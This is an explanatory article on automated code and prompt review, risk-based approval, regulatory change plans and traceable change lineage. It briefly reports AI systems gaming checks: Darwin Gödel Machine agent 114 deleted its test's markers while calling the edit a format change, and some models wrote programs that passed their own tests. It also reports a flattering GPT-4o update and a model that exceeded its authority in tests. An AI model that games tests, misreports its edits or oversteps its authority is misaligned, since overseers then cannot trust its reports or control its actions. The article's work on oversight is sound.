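Help Net Security's *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* describes a documentation page that confused a customer by wrongly implying that a certain key could retrieve some kinds of usage data. A product manager asked an agent whether anyone was fixing the page, and the agent opened a pull request. Code Review found nothing serious, a documentation reviewer and then Claude Approvals approved the change, and the correction was merged that evening.

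Claude writes about 90% of the code for Anthropic's Claude Code team, which sorts changes into three risk groups. One classifier assigns the group, and a second can send a change to a human reviewer even if its group doesn't require one. The examples below come from @IT's *「まだPRで疲弊してるの？」*, a Japanese summary of the team's report. A flag is a switch that turns a feature on or off without a new release.

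| Risk | Examples | People who must approve |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Documentation, wording, internal features, additions behind a flag | None, if the automatic reviews and security checks pass |
| Medium | Ordinary product changes, caching, the automatic updater, system prompts | One |
| High | The riskiest code, and a few cases that always need two approvals | Two |

The requirement for one person can be weaker than it sounds. Wang writes that the team's goal is for most changes to involve at most one person, who can be the author. Spargo, in *Anthropic launches Claude Ship to let AI agents approve code*, notes that customers can also decide whether the author counts. An author who only asked an agent for the change may approve it without reading it, so the approval may show only that someone wanted the change.

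A team also has to make sure that approval comes after the last edit. PR Steward may edit a change after a reviewer has approved it, which leaves the approval attached to an outdated version. Since September 2026, teams have been able to let GitHub's own AI reviewer give approvals that count towards a repository's requirements. According to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026), such an approval lapses when someone pushes new code. Anthropic advises teams to apply the same rule to all approvals. It also warns that a bot's approval may satisfy a rule requiring "one approval", so a team that wants a person to approve changes has to name people as the owners of each part of the code. The file containing the approval policy needs a human owner too, since changing it affects every later decision.

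Repeated repairs can overfit code to its reviewer. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) mentions a pull request that went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight. In each round, the repairing agent learns what the reviewer objects to. By the end, the code may be good, or it may just suit that reviewer, as a prompt can become fitted to an evaluation set that a team keeps reusing. A fresh reviewer at the end could help tell which has happened.

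### Observing before approving

Anthropic recommends that most customers start Claude Approvals in observe-only mode, in which it reports what it would have decided while people continue to decide. Clinton's team similarly has new AI reviewers post comments for people to approve, and also tries to sneak malicious changes past the reviewers.

Suppose the shop's engineers observe 300 changes. The agent would have approved 200 of them, and people found nothing wrong with any of those 200. As with the refund rule, the true rate of faulty approvals could still be as high as 1.5%, or higher if people missed something. With planted faults, the result doesn't depend on people noticing problems, because the team already knows the right answer.

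After launch, Anthropic's staff review a sample of the automatic approvals, weighted towards the risky ones. If one approval in a thousand is bad, a reviewer using a purely random sample would have to read about a thousand to find one.

### What the company's figures show

From June to September 2026, the number of pull requests merged on the Claude Code team more than doubled, while the share later reverted fell by more than 40%. The Tech Portal points out that nobody has checked these figures independently. Even if they are accurate, the number of reverts may still have risen. If merges exactly doubled and the share fell by exactly 40%, there were 20% more reverts. The share would also fall if agents split the same work into smaller pull requests.

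The figures also don't isolate the effect of automatic approval, because the same team runs tests on every change, has people approve the riskier ones, tries new features on Anthropic's employees first and releases them gradually. ITPro's *Anthropic's new Claude Ship service hands the reins to agents* quotes the company as saying that Claude's review is one layer of a broader process and that Ship may miss bugs and security vulnerabilities.

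Clinton estimates that the company's current automated checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. That is a real benefit because people had missed all of those bugs, but some other layer would still need to catch the remaining two-thirds or so.

### Intercom's automatic approvals

Intercom, which makes customer-service software, lets an AI system approve 19.2% of its pull requests with no human reviewer. Intercom's *AI is approving our pull requests* describes separate agents that check the problem description, the change's safety and logic, and whether the change does what its author said it would. The system evaluates 60% of all pull requests, so it approves about a third of those it evaluates. It rejects large pull requests with a request to split them. Any engineer can ask for a human review, and whoever ships a change has to watch it go live.

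In one test on old changes, the system flagged a one-line text change that looked harmless. The engineers assumed the flag was a mistake until they found that the new wording contradicted a validation rule elsewhere in the code.

Intercom began with a pilot of just over 100 pull requests and had to revert none of them. This is weak evidence, because the company reverts only 0.53% of its AI-written backend changes overall. At that rate, a batch of 100 would have no reverts about 59% of the time, regardless of who approved it.

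The company also compares that 0.53% with 5.39% for backend changes written by people. This comparison is between authors, not approvers, and people may well keep the difficult work for themselves. Since agents drive over 93% of Intercom's pull requests, the remaining human changes are probably unusual. Intercom could test whether automatic approval is as safe as human approval by randomly assigning eligible changes to one or the other. It would need about 4,700 changes in each group to reliably tell a revert rate of 0.5% from one of 1%.

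Over the nine months in which Intercom doubled its productivity, deployments doubled and downtime from faulty code changes fell by 35%. This is better evidence than a falling share of reverts, because total downtime fell even though deployments doubled. It shows that a company can automate some approvals and become more reliable, but not that automating them caused the improvement, because many other things changed at the same time.

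### When author and reviewer share blind spots

If Claude both writes and reviews a change, it may miss the same fault twice. Clinton says Anthropic addresses this by giving each reviewing agent one narrow task and its own context, and that such agents "do not share biases and blindspots". Separate contexts help against some errors, because a reviewer that hasn't seen the author's reasoning can't be persuaded by it. But the agents still run on similar models, and Clinton gives no measurement to support his claim.

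Using several AI reviewers helps much less if they tend to miss the same faults. Suppose three reviewers each miss 20% of faults. If their misses are independent, all three miss the same fault 0.8% of the time. But suppose the reviewers are copies of a model that never recognises 10% of faults, and each copy independently misses one in nine of the rest. Each still misses 20% overall, but all three miss the same fault slightly over 10% of the time, and adding a hundred more copies would not bring this below 10%.

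In Atari experiments by Guo and colleagues, models wrote programs that passed the models' own tests but played badly. This is a reason to worry, but because the models were checking their own work, the result may overstate the problem for a separate reviewer that looks for faults.

Defenders of AI review reply that human review is worse than people assume. In a July 2026 study of 802 developers, He et al. reported that human reviewers are overloaded. Intercom says the same of its own engineers, and worries that people under pressure glance at a change, skim its description and click "approve". It adds that people had reviewed and approved every product change that caused a past outage.

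The same thing happens with smaller decisions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue," in which users who are asked to approve each command eventually stop paying attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that automated checks caught more dangerous commands than manual review did in the company's tests. This result may not carry over to approving a whole change, which is a much harder task than approving one command.

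The reply shows that a tired person is a poor check, but not that a second copy of the model is a good one. A second reviewer helps by catching faults the first one missed, and a team can measure this by planting faults. Suppose engineers plant 100 faults and the AI reviewer misses 20. A second AI reviewer that misses only 18 of the 100 might catch just 2 of those 20, while a person who misses 40 might catch 12. In that case the person adds more, despite missing more faults overall. A reviewer built on another company's model might miss different faults, but the engineers would have to test that too.

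A head of support who reads every change loses focus and catches little. She has time to look at the conversations as well as the prompt if she reviews only the changes where a mistake would do serious harm or be hard to reverse.

### What carries over from code to prompts and models

Claude Ship and Intercom's system approve code changes, but much of their process would work equally well for prompts and models: one agent repairs a change and another approves it, a written policy sorts changes by risk, new reviewers start in observe-only mode, and any edit cancels earlier approvals.

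The evidence applies less well to prompts. Code that breaks often fails a test or crashes, and then someone reverts it. A prompt that makes an assistant slightly too eager to agree doesn't cause a crash, so the shop could infer much less about its prompts from a low revert rate than Intercom can about its code. The reviewer also has to run the prompt and look at the results, because nobody can trace a sentence through a language model the way an AI code reviewer can trace which functions call a changed line.

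Intercom's preference for small changes is only partly useful here, because a short edit to a prompt is easier to test and undo but can still alter every reply. The Claude Code team seems to take a similar view, since it requires a person's approval for changes to system prompts but not for other wording changes.

With new weights, the reviewer has to rely mostly on how the model behaves.

### Two decisions about whole models

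OpenAI has publicly made this kind of judgment about two models, with opposite results. Neither model is known to have come from an automatic loop, but a team running such a loop would face the same choice.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that flattered people and agreed with them too readily. The company withdrew it within days. By OpenAI's account, the offline evaluations looked good and users in the live experiment seemed to like the new version, but some expert testers had said that its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, and it relied on the evaluation and experiment results despite the testers' concerns.

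The gate did not test for flattery, and the live experiment could not make up for this, because people may well rate a flattering answer highly. The testers noticed the problem but had no measurements to weigh against the figures. OpenAI could have built a test from their doubts, for example a few hundred questions in which the user is wrong and a good answer has to say so. Comparing the old and new versions on these questions would have taken far less time than withdrawing the new version.

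In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within the scope of its authority. Test results are harder to overrule than a tester's impression. OpenAI could also expect to stop most of the harm from a flattering model by replacing it, but an agent that exceeds its authority may already have deleted files or entered someone else's system by then.

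People outside the company can't tell whether shelving the model was right, since nobody will see what it would have done. But unlike with the GPT-4o release, a bad result on one question was enough to stop the launch, however good the other results were. Testers of a whole model need at least the power to delay a release until someone has investigated their objection.

### Minimum review by kind of change

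The table assumes that the candidate has already passed a sound gate. If a change fits several rows, the strictest one applies. Legal duties may require more than the table lists. A team can approve some narrow ranges of change in advance.

| Kind of change | Minimum review | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Technical setting within a fixed, tested range | None for each change, but a person samples the decisions | The gate can measure nearly all the effects, and reversal is quick |
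| Prompt wording, with the same tools and data | One person reads the edit and the conversations that differ most | A short edit can change every reply in ways the gate doesn't measure |
| Route between models | One person checks the rule, its cost and where the data goes | The rule is easy to read, but rollback can't recover data sent to another company |
| Agent program, with the same permissions | One programmer who did not request the change | Later versions inherit its faults |
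| New tool, permission or source of data | Two people, one of them responsible for the data or system concerned | The candidate can now cause harm that rollback won't repair |
| Test, grader, gate or approval policy | Two people, with no AI approval counting towards the total | A fault here affects the decision on every later candidate |
| Reward function or training recipe | One specialist reads it, and testers examine a model trained with it | The text doesn't show what the trained model will do |
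| New weights or a replacement model | Testers who can block the release, a fresh look at permissions, and a staged launch | No one can read the difference, and it affects everything the system does |

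## Approving a range of changes in advance

Suppose the support shop's engineers let a script adjust the time limit on order lookups. They allow anything from 2 to 6 seconds, as long as failed lookups don't become more common and nine in ten replies still arrive within 10 seconds. Once they have tested and approved this range and these conditions, the script can raise the limit from 4 to 4.5 seconds overnight, but raising it to 7 seconds needs a person's approval.

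Reviewers set a *pre-approved range* by deciding once which parts of a system may change, by how much and under which tests. A gate may then deploy any candidate inside the range without new approval.

In a case-by-case review, the reviewer sees the version that will go live. When she approves a range of changes, she approves versions that nobody has written yet, so she has to work out the worst candidate that could still pass. This is easy when the range covers a time limit, but very hard when it covers a page of English text.

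A team could approve the proposer instead of a range of changes, for instance by letting a language model change prompts freely because its last fifty were good. But that record doesn't limit what the next prompt can contain, and it becomes much less informative when someone replaces the underlying model. An approved range applies to every candidate, whoever wrote it. The range can still become less safe when the proposer improves, because a more capable proposer may find a candidate within it that is harmful but passes the tests.

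### Medical devices in the United States

A company that sells a medical device in the United States generally has to apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) again before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A law from December 2022, the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs § 360e–4*, exempts changes that fit a *predetermined change control plan* that the FDA has authorised. The device must be safe and effective without any of the planned changes, so a company can't get an unsafe or ineffective device approved by promising to improve it.

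The current guidance for AI is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). It recommends that a plan contain:

- a description of the planned modifications;
- a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them;
- an assessment of their impact, including benefits and risks.

Suppose a program looks for pneumonia on chest X-rays. Its plan might let the company retrain the model on images from new hospitals, provided that the new model finds at least 92% of cases in an independent test. If the new model finds 93%, the company could release it without a new application. It would need a new application to release a model that finds 91%, or one that also looks for broken ribs, since the plan doesn't cover them.

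The company itself checks whether a change fits the plan and documents its reasoning. Under the 2024 edition of the FDA's guidance, the plan must list the change and the company must follow the protocol. If the company skips part of the protocol, even a listed change will probably need a new application. If the company departs from the plan, selling the device is generally illegal, and the FDA can seize it.

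A plan can cover both automatic changes and changes that involve people. However, Healthcare Dive reported that an FDA official said in November 2024 that the agency had authorised plans but no adaptive AI device, meaning one that updates itself. The early plans therefore provide evidence only about updates that people help to release.

### The EU AI Act

In the EU, a high-risk AI system must pass a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the AI Act's requirements, and must be assessed again after a "substantial modification". The European Commission's *Recital 128* gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples of changes that may affect compliance, and it treats a system with a new intended purpose as a new system.

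The Act makes an exception for systems that continue to learn after release. Under the wording in myctrl.tools' *Article 43.4*, a change is not a substantial modification if the provider determined it at the first assessment and included it in the technical documentation.

The FDA reviews a company's plan before the company can use it. In the EU, a provider of credit-scoring software carries out the conformity assessment itself under Article 43(2), so it may be the only one to examine the range of changes beforehand. It's unclear whether an agent counts as "continuing to learn" if a separate program rewrites its prompt. The recital describes systems that automatically adapt how they carry out their functions, which arguably covers a rewrite that a gate deploys by itself but probably not one that an engineer installs by hand.

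These rules don't bind lenders yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the high-risk duties for credit scoring to 2 December 2027. For high-risk AI built into products that other EU laws regulate, the new date is 2 August 2028.

### Bank models in the United States

US bank regulators have no equivalent procedure. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced the 2011 guidance on model risk. Under the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), when and how a bank checks a model depends partly on how often and how much the model changes. A bank that retrains a loan-default model every month could therefore reasonably define a range for the monthly updates, but no regulator would approve the range in advance.

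The guidance is not binding, and regulators will not criticise a bank just for not following it. It is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI and leaves banks to choose suitable controls for them. A US bank that wants an agent to edit its own prompts therefore has no official example to follow.

### A credit agent that can change only its harness

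In *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface*, Akhtyamov (2026) proposes a range of permitted changes for agents of this kind and tests it in a simulation. The model's weights stay fixed and only the harness may change. Some edits adjust a check that the agent already uses. Others replace it with one from a typed library, a collection of named checks with fixed input and output formats. Akhtyamov argues that a supervisor can review such edits because each is a text diff with a cause and a test result attached. The drawback is that the agent can't learn anything that its instructions and checks can't express.

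The simulated agent screens alerts about the owners of companies. An alert might concern bad press or a political office, for example. The agent flags it if that type of alert counts and the person holds at least 25% through the first company in the ownership chain. After 16,100 of 23,000 alerts, the rule changes in one of these ways:

- the threshold rises;
- some types of alert stop counting;
- the threshold applies to the person's effective stake, which is the product of the stakes along the chain. Someone who owns 50% of a company that owns 40% of another has an effective stake of 20%.

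Each change makes the old check flag too many alerts. A search program then picks edits at random from those allowed for the most common recent errors. Analysts review every flagged alert but only 5% of the cleared ones, so the program receives the false alarms but few of the alerts that were wrongly cleared.

The gate tests each edit on stored alerts, using correct answers under the new rule. Let n be the number of alerts on which the type of error in question is possible, b the number on which only the current version makes it, and c the number on which only the candidate does. The reduction in errors is g = (b − c)/n, and the candidate must satisfy

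g − 1.96 × √( (b + c)/n² − (b − c)²/n³ ) > 0

This means the lower end of a 95% interval for the reduction must be above zero. The candidate must also get wrong no more than 0.5% of the alerts that the current version gets right.

Akhtyamov compared this gate with a greedy one, which promoted any edit that made fewer visible errors on the latest 500 alerts. Each gate had 90 runs.

| | Full gate | Greedy gate |
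|---|---|---|
| Edits tested | 7,449 | 5,353 |
| Edits promoted | 144 | 550 |
| Promoted edits that increased errors on separate stored alerts | 0 | 309 |
| Runs that ended with more than 10% of flags missed | 0 | 49 |

In the middle version of the second rule change, both gates reduced false alarms from 36.9% to 2.0%. But under the greedy gate, the agent missed an average of 79.7% of the alerts it should have flagged, compared with 1.8% under the full gate. The agent under the greedy gate had removed false alarms mainly by flagging fewer alerts. When the threshold rose, the greedy gate did almost as well as the full one, because flagging fewer alerts was the right response.

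All 309 harmful edits were inside the permitted range. Limiting what the program could change did not prevent them, so most of the protection came from the tests.

### A rejected edit

In one run, the new rule used effective stakes. The first candidate would have stopped the agent from flagging formal designations, one of the five types of alert. Across the 4,561 stored alerts that the agent should have cleared, it removed 287 false alarms and added 4. This lowered the false alarm rate by 6.2 percentage points (interval 5.5 to 6.9), so the candidate easily met the first condition.

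However, it also got 864 of the 6,696 alerts wrong that the current version got right. That is 12.9%, far above the 0.5% limit, so the gate rejected the candidate. Many of these alerts were for designated owners above the threshold, whom the agent would now have cleared.

After 21 failed edits to the existing check, the program began drawing candidates from the library. The gate promoted the fifth of these, which used the effective stake. It reduced false alarms by 26.3 points and got only 21 previously correct alerts wrong.

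### What the simulation leaves open

Neither the search program nor the agent was a language model, and the agent applied a fixed rule with 2% random errors. The library also contained the right check from the start. With two checks, five types of alert and perhaps a dozen plausible thresholds, the range contained fewer than a thousand versions, and a script could have tried them all. The study therefore shows that the gate can pick a good edit from a short list, but not that a language model could write one or that the gate could handle free text.

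Akhtyamov acknowledges that the zero in the table is weak evidence. The separate alerts came from the same stream as the gate's alerts, and the same rule supplied the answers for both, so an edit that passed on one set would almost always pass on the other. The low rate of missed flags on later alerts is more informative. The gate also tested about 83 edits per run on the same alerts without an error budget. This did no harm here, probably because the useful edits had large effects.

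The design still depends on someone to write the new rule as a program, and the system will follow any mistake in it. When the gate used answers based on the old rule, it rejected all 8,490 candidates, including the exactly correct version 470 times.

The 0.5% limit also blocked some good changes. In the hardest setting, the gate rejected the correct check 24 times, and five of the ten runs never recovered. With a limit of 1%, all ten runs recovered, and the gate still promoted nothing harmful. The data were synthetic and included no protected characteristics such as ethnicity, so the study couldn't test for discrimination. No supervisor has reviewed the design.

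### Three candidates

Suppose the shop's proposer changes "Tell the customer the return deadline" to "Tell the customer the return deadline for their country". If the shop approved all edits of up to ten words in advance, it would approve this one, which adds three. It would also approve adding "Accept late returns if the customer seems upset", which has eight words, and the shop's 200 questions may not include an upset customer.

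A library of approved paragraphs works better. The head of support could approve four versions of each of the prompt's five paragraphs and let the proposer combine them. She would read 20 paragraphs to approve a range of 1,024 prompts. Each combination would still have to pass the tests, since two harmless paragraphs can contradict each other. Someone would still have to read any freely reworded instruction, because it would be outside the range.

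Sending requests to a different vendor's model may also take only a one-line change, but the new model can behave differently on every request, and customers' messages go to another company. No approved range should include this change until someone has reviewed the vendor and the model. The Federal Reserve's guidance similarly calls for banks to validate vendors' models, even though vendors may not share their code or data. Once the shop has approved two models, it can let the proposer choose which requests go to each, within a cost limit.

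Even then, a vendor can update its model while the route stays the same, and Akhtyamov's design doesn't protect against this. The shop should ask for a fixed version and regularly send the model a standard set of questions to detect changes. In August 2026, the FDA raised the same problem in a discussion paper (not guidance) on medical devices that use generative AI. The National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that manufacturers may need to monitor the underlying model as well as their own.

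When the proposer changes a reward, it matters whether it adjusts numbers or changes the definition. A video service might let the proposer vary the weight of watch time against survey answers by up to 10%, if the gate evaluates each trained model on outcomes that don't depend on those weights. The service should still launch each model in stages.

A new reward definition, such as one that also rewards sharing, changes the service's goal. The reviewers could not have chosen suitable tests for it in advance, and if the gate uses the reward as its score, the candidate would be changing the score used to judge it. In Akhtyamov's simulation, people decide what the agent should flag, and the program only searches for a way to do it. A new reward definition needs fresh approval because it is also a decision about what the system should do.

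### Cumulative drift

A range usually has to tolerate small losses, because noise makes even a good candidate look slightly worse on some tests. If each candidate may score up to a fraction ε below its predecessor, then after k changes the score can be as low as

(1 − ε)ᵏ × the original score

With ε = 2%, twenty changes that are each within the limit can reduce the score to 0.98²⁰, or about 67%, of its original value. SEAL's sealed audit has the same weakness, and so does Akhtyamov's gate, which compares each candidate only with the deployed version. No run of that gate promoted more than four edits, though, so the losses had little chance to add up.

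Random gains and losses would partly cancel out, but the worst case becomes likely when the proposer is rewarded for something else. For example, if the shop asks it to make replies cheaper, a typical candidate might drop an instruction that helps with a few questions. Each cut could pass, and the proposer would have a reason to keep making them.

The remedy is to compare each candidate with the last version a person approved as well as with its predecessor. Suppose the shop allows a loss of 2% against the predecessor and 5% against the approved version. Two successive losses of 2% leave 96% of the approved version's score. A third would leave 94%, so the gate would reject that candidate. The shop needs both limits because, with only the 5% limit, a prompt that had gained 10% could lose the whole gain without anyone noticing.

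Under US device law, a company can get some devices cleared by showing that they are substantially equivalent to one already on the market. If the older device has changed under a plan, the U.S. Code allows a comparison only with the version from before those changes, unless the FDA has cleared the changed version in a later application. This rule keeps drift in the older device from carrying over to other devices, but it doesn't limit how far the older device itself can drift.

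The second comparison has drawbacks. If the gate uses new questions each time, it has to run three versions instead of two, and the approved one may need a model that its vendor has since withdrawn. The gate will also reject more good candidates. Version 14 got 158 of the 200 questions right, so a limit of 5% requires at least 151. If a new prompt is exactly as good but the two disagree on 40 questions, it will score below 151 by chance about 13% of the time.

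The approved version can also become too easy to beat. After the rule changes in Akhtyamov's simulation, the original check wrongly flagged between 13% and 46% of the alerts it should have cleared, so even a poor candidate could have looked good by comparison. A person therefore has to approve a new version for comparison whenever the task changes. If she also approves a new one each time the score has fallen by 5%, the losses add up again in larger steps, so she should also check the total loss since the first approved version.

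Neither limit covers behaviour that the tests don't measure. Twenty edits could each make the assistant slightly pushier without changing any score. The head of support might see nothing wrong with any one edit, but she would be more likely to notice the overall change if she compared version 34 with version 14. The shop could make the range expire after twenty changes or three months, whichever comes first, and renew it only after she has made that comparison.

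## Keeping the lineage of changes traceable

To compare version 34 of the support prompt with version 14, the shop needs both texts. To find out which edit made the assistant pushier, it also needs everything in between. Lineage is the record that makes this possible, and it takes the form of a graph. Each node is a version, and an arrow runs from each version to every version that a person or program made from it. The details of the change are attached to the arrow. With a complete graph, anyone can find out, for each deployed version:

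- what changed;
- which parent it came from;
- who or what proposed the change;
- what evidence the gate accepted it on;
- who approved it;
- which users had it, and when.

A version number doesn't show which earlier version a prompt was based on. After the fault with Norwegian return deadlines, the engineer restored version 14. The next prompt will be version 16 but will be based on 14, and someone who sees only the numbers would assume that it contains the edits from 15.

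An activity log lists events in order. GitHub's *Enterprise AI Controls & agent control plane now generally available* (2026) describes a log that administrators can filter by agent. Such a log might show that an agent opened the prompt file 31 times on Tuesday, but not which of its twenty rewrites became version 15. A log may also be empty because nobody enabled storage. According to GitLab's *Audit AI events*, the company's software doesn't store agents' sessions until someone turns storage on.

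The stated reason for a change can be wrong. Agent 114 in the Darwin Gödel Machine described its edit as a move to a "structured format", but the edit deleted the markers its test relied on.

### One complete record

The shop could store the following for version 15 (the dates and hashes are invented for this example). A hash is a short string that a program calculates from a file's contents.

| Field | Entry |
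|---|---|
| Parent | Version 14, hash 7c1e… |
| Candidate | Version 15, hash b042… |
| Difference | The lines added and removed |
| Proposer | The language model's exact version, its instructions and the 40 failed conversations it read |
| Model that answers customers | Exact version and settings |
| Evaluation set | Set 3, 200 questions, hash 91fa… |
| Paired results | Only version 15 right: 25. Only version 14 right: 15. Same result: 160. Improper refunds: 0 |
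| Siblings | 19 other rewrites tested, with texts and results |
| Gate | Rule 2: at least six more right answers and no improper refunds |
| Live trial | 5% of customers, 2–8 March, with results |
| Approver | Head of support, 9 March, after reading the prompt and 30 listed conversations |
| Rollout | All customers from 10 March |
| Rollback target | Version 14, last tested 9 March |
| Later events | Rolled back 9 April because of the wrong return deadline for Norway |

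Changing even a comma in a prompt changes its hash, so an engineer can compare hashes to check that the deployed prompt is the one that passed the test. The label "version 15" can't guarantee this, because someone could attach it to a different file.

The record needs paired results because totals don't show how strong the evidence was. A score of 168 against 158 could mean 25 wins and 15 losses, or 10 wins and no losses. A result of 25 to 15 or better would happen by chance 7.7% of the time, but 10 to 0 would happen only 0.1% of the time.

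When the Norwegian complaint arrives, the engineer can look up the edited line about deadlines. She can then check whether set 3 contained any Norwegian questions and whether any of the 30 conversations came from Norway. If not, she knows to add Norwegian questions to set 4.

Approvals need to be recorded as carefully as test results. GitLab's *How to govern agentic AI, MCPs, and AI code assistants* (2026) recommends storing each exception with the name of the person who granted it and the version of the policy in force, instead of leaving it in a chat thread. GitLab sells software for this, but the advice is sound. If the head of support approved a prompt that gave only five more right answers, a later reader should be able to tell that she made an exception and that the gate didn't malfunction.

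Some prompts also have parents that aren't prompts. GitLab generates some of the instruction files for its coding agents from its documentation, and sends changes to the team that owns the source document. If a script copies the shop's return deadlines from its policy page into the prompt, the version of the page it copied from belongs in the graph.

### Why rejected candidates have to stay

Suppose the shop deleted the 19 losing rewrites and kept only the winner's 25 to 15. If it had tested just one rewrite, the 7.7% would stand. With 20 independent rewrites, all exactly as good as version 14, the chance that at least one does this well is

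1 − (1 − 0.077)²⁰ ≈ 80%

The same scores are therefore fairly good evidence in one case and almost none in the other, and we can tell which case applies only from the number of siblings. REUSE also needs this number to calculate its error budget.

The calculation depends on how many candidates the shop tested on the evaluation set. If the proposer drafts 50 prompts and drops 30 before anyone scores them on that set, the count is 20. The shop should record when each candidate was dropped, because a total alone doesn't show whether it includes candidates that were never scored.

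Rejected candidates also show whether the gate is too strict. In Akhtyamov's credit simulation, the gate rejected 5,640 candidates because they brought no significant improvement and 1,665 because they spoiled too many right answers. The correct check was among the rejects, so a log of only the accepted edits would not have shown that the gate's limit was too tight.

The texts, at twenty pages a day, take up very little storage. Rejected models take up far more. At two bytes per weight, a model with 27 billion weights fills 54 gigabytes. A team can delete these model files if it keeps the code, the data version, the settings and the scores, though it may be unable to recreate exactly the same weights.

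### The journal, the archive and the gate log

YouTube's agents share an experiment journal, which *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* describes as a history of all configurations with their offline scores and any live results. The agent that nominates candidates must submit each proposal with exactly two fields. The "explanation" briefly describes the change and why it might help, and the "delta" is the change itself, such as replacing the Adagrad optimizer with RMSprop at a learning rate of 0.005.

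A program can check the delta by applying it to the parent file and comparing the result with the file used in training, but there is no similar check for whether an explanation gives the real reason for a change. An explanation is still useful if it includes a prediction, such as that the change will help with long videos, because engineers can later look at the results for long videos.

The agent writes each delta against the model's current configuration, which changes whenever YouTube launches something. A delta written in March may therefore produce a different model when applied to the June configuration. To rebuild an old candidate, engineers need both the delta and the configuration it was written against, or at least that configuration's hash and location.

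The journal is mainly meant to help the agents make better proposals, which affects how it presents past results. The agent did worse when the engineers sorted the history by date instead of by score (an average loss of 0.06, versus −0.84), though the intervals overlap. But an investigator needs the dates, and if the journal stores them, engineers can sort it either way.

The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive is a tree in which each node is an agent and each line connects an agent to one it produced by rewriting itself. Zhang and colleagues show each agent's score and the number of tasks it was tested on. The number of tasks matters because 40% on 10 tasks is much weaker evidence than 40% on 200. Each of the 80 rounds produced one agent, so a reader can work out how many broken agents were left out of the archive, but can't tell from the archive alone what was wrong with them.

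Akhtyamov's log was designed for outside reviewers. The gate writes a record before it deploys anything. Each record contains hashes of the versions before and after the edit, plus the hash of the previous record, so deleting or reordering records breaks the chain. Akhtyamov checked all 540 logs from the experiments, which held 43,814 records in total, and every chain was intact. However, someone who controls the whole log could alter a record and recalculate every hash after it. To guard against this, a team can regularly send the latest hash to someone outside its control, such as an auditor.

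| | YouTube's journal | Darwin Gödel Machine's archive | Akhtyamov's log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change | Delta | Code difference | Edit, with hashes before and after |
| Parent | The configuration current at the time | The agent that rewrote itself | The deployed version |
| Evidence | Offline score and any live results | Score and number of tasks | Test result and reason for rejection |
| Unsuccessful candidates | Kept | Kept if they run and can edit code | Kept |
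| Approver | Not described | None, since nobody deployed the agents | The gate itself |

When comparing systems, Akhtyamov gives the Darwin Gödel Machine no credit for a change record that an outside reviewer could use, while Zhang and colleagues say their archive provides a traceable lineage for review. The archive does show what changed and where it came from, which was enough to expose agent 114, but a bank examiner would also want to know who approved the change.

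### Standards for describing lineage

W3C, the web standards organisation, published a general vocabulary for such records in *PROV-DM* (2013). It has three basic types. Entities are things, such as a prompt or a set of questions. Activities are events that use or produce entities, such as a rewrite or a test. Agents are people, organisations or programs that bear some responsibility.

In the shop's case, the rewriting used version 14 and the 40 conversations and generated version 15. The language model did the rewriting on behalf of the shop. PROV calls this delegation, and the delegating party keeps some responsibility for the outcome. The vocabulary can also describe where a record itself came from, which is useful if an agent writes the log.

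The W3C provenance standard distinguishes using something from deriving something from it. If a painter mixes a colour but never puts it on the canvas, the paint was used, but the painting doesn't derive from it. The standard lets whoever writes the record decide when a derivation exists. With language models, it is often impossible to tell. The prompt for YouTube's agent can include about a hundred past results, and nobody can say for certain which of them shaped a proposal. The safest record lists all of them as used and only the edited file as the parent.

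Model registries such as MLflow record part of the lineage graph. But to find out which version customers had on 20 March, the shop also needs a record of when the name "champion" moved from one version to another.

*Agent Trace* (2026), from Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI, proposes a common way to mark which code an AI system wrote. The usual tool for tracing a line of code, git blame, shows which change last touched the line. It doesn't show whether a person or an AI made that change, as Thoughtworks' *Agent Trace* (2026) points out. An Agent Trace record marks a range of lines as human, AI, mixed or unknown, and can add the model's name and a link to the conversation that produced the lines.

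The format requires very little. The shortest valid example in the specification marks 50 lines as written by AI without naming the model. There are no standard fields for test results, approvers or rejected alternatives, though a company can add its own. The link to the conversation is useful only while someone stores the conversation. Cursor explicitly leaves out any judgment of code quality.

Agent Trace is still a draft, at version 0.1.0. Cognition's *Agent Trace* (2026) lists Cloudflare, Vercel and Google's Jules among its supporters, but in April Thoughtworks advised its readers only to assess it. A separate draft by Birkholz and Heldt (2026) combines marks on files with a replayable record of the agent's session, so a reader could see how the code was produced as well as who wrote it.

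TRACE, another new standard with a confusingly similar name, was taken on by the Linux Foundation in August 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence* (2026) compares TRACE's output to a tamper-resistant receipt for an agent's activity. It could help prove what an agent did in a session, but the shop would still need a lineage record to show which prompt descended from which.

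### What a signature proves

Suppose the shop's gate writes "the text with hash b042… passed rule 2 on evaluation set 3" and signs it with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly this statement. A signed statement that attaches claims to a file's hash is called an attestation, and in-toto is an open framework that standardizes the format of attestations.

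SLSA, a set of industry guidelines against tampering with software, recommends requiring an explicit attestation for each file rather than relying on access settings meant to let only approved files through, which are very hard to get right and keep right. In one attack it describes, someone used leaked credentials to upload a malicious file to the place where Codecov's users downloaded its software. An attestation would have shown that the file didn't come from the normal build process. The shop could get similar protection by having its deployment script refuse any prompt without a valid attestation from the gate.

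The signature doesn't prove the statement is true. If a faulty grader marked 20 wrong answers as right, the gate would sign the inflated score. VirtusLab's *Build Provenance and Attestations* makes the same point about software builds, where each field in a record is only a claim until evidence supports it. SLSA doesn't cover code quality or malicious producers, and a file's rating doesn't apply to the other software it depends on.

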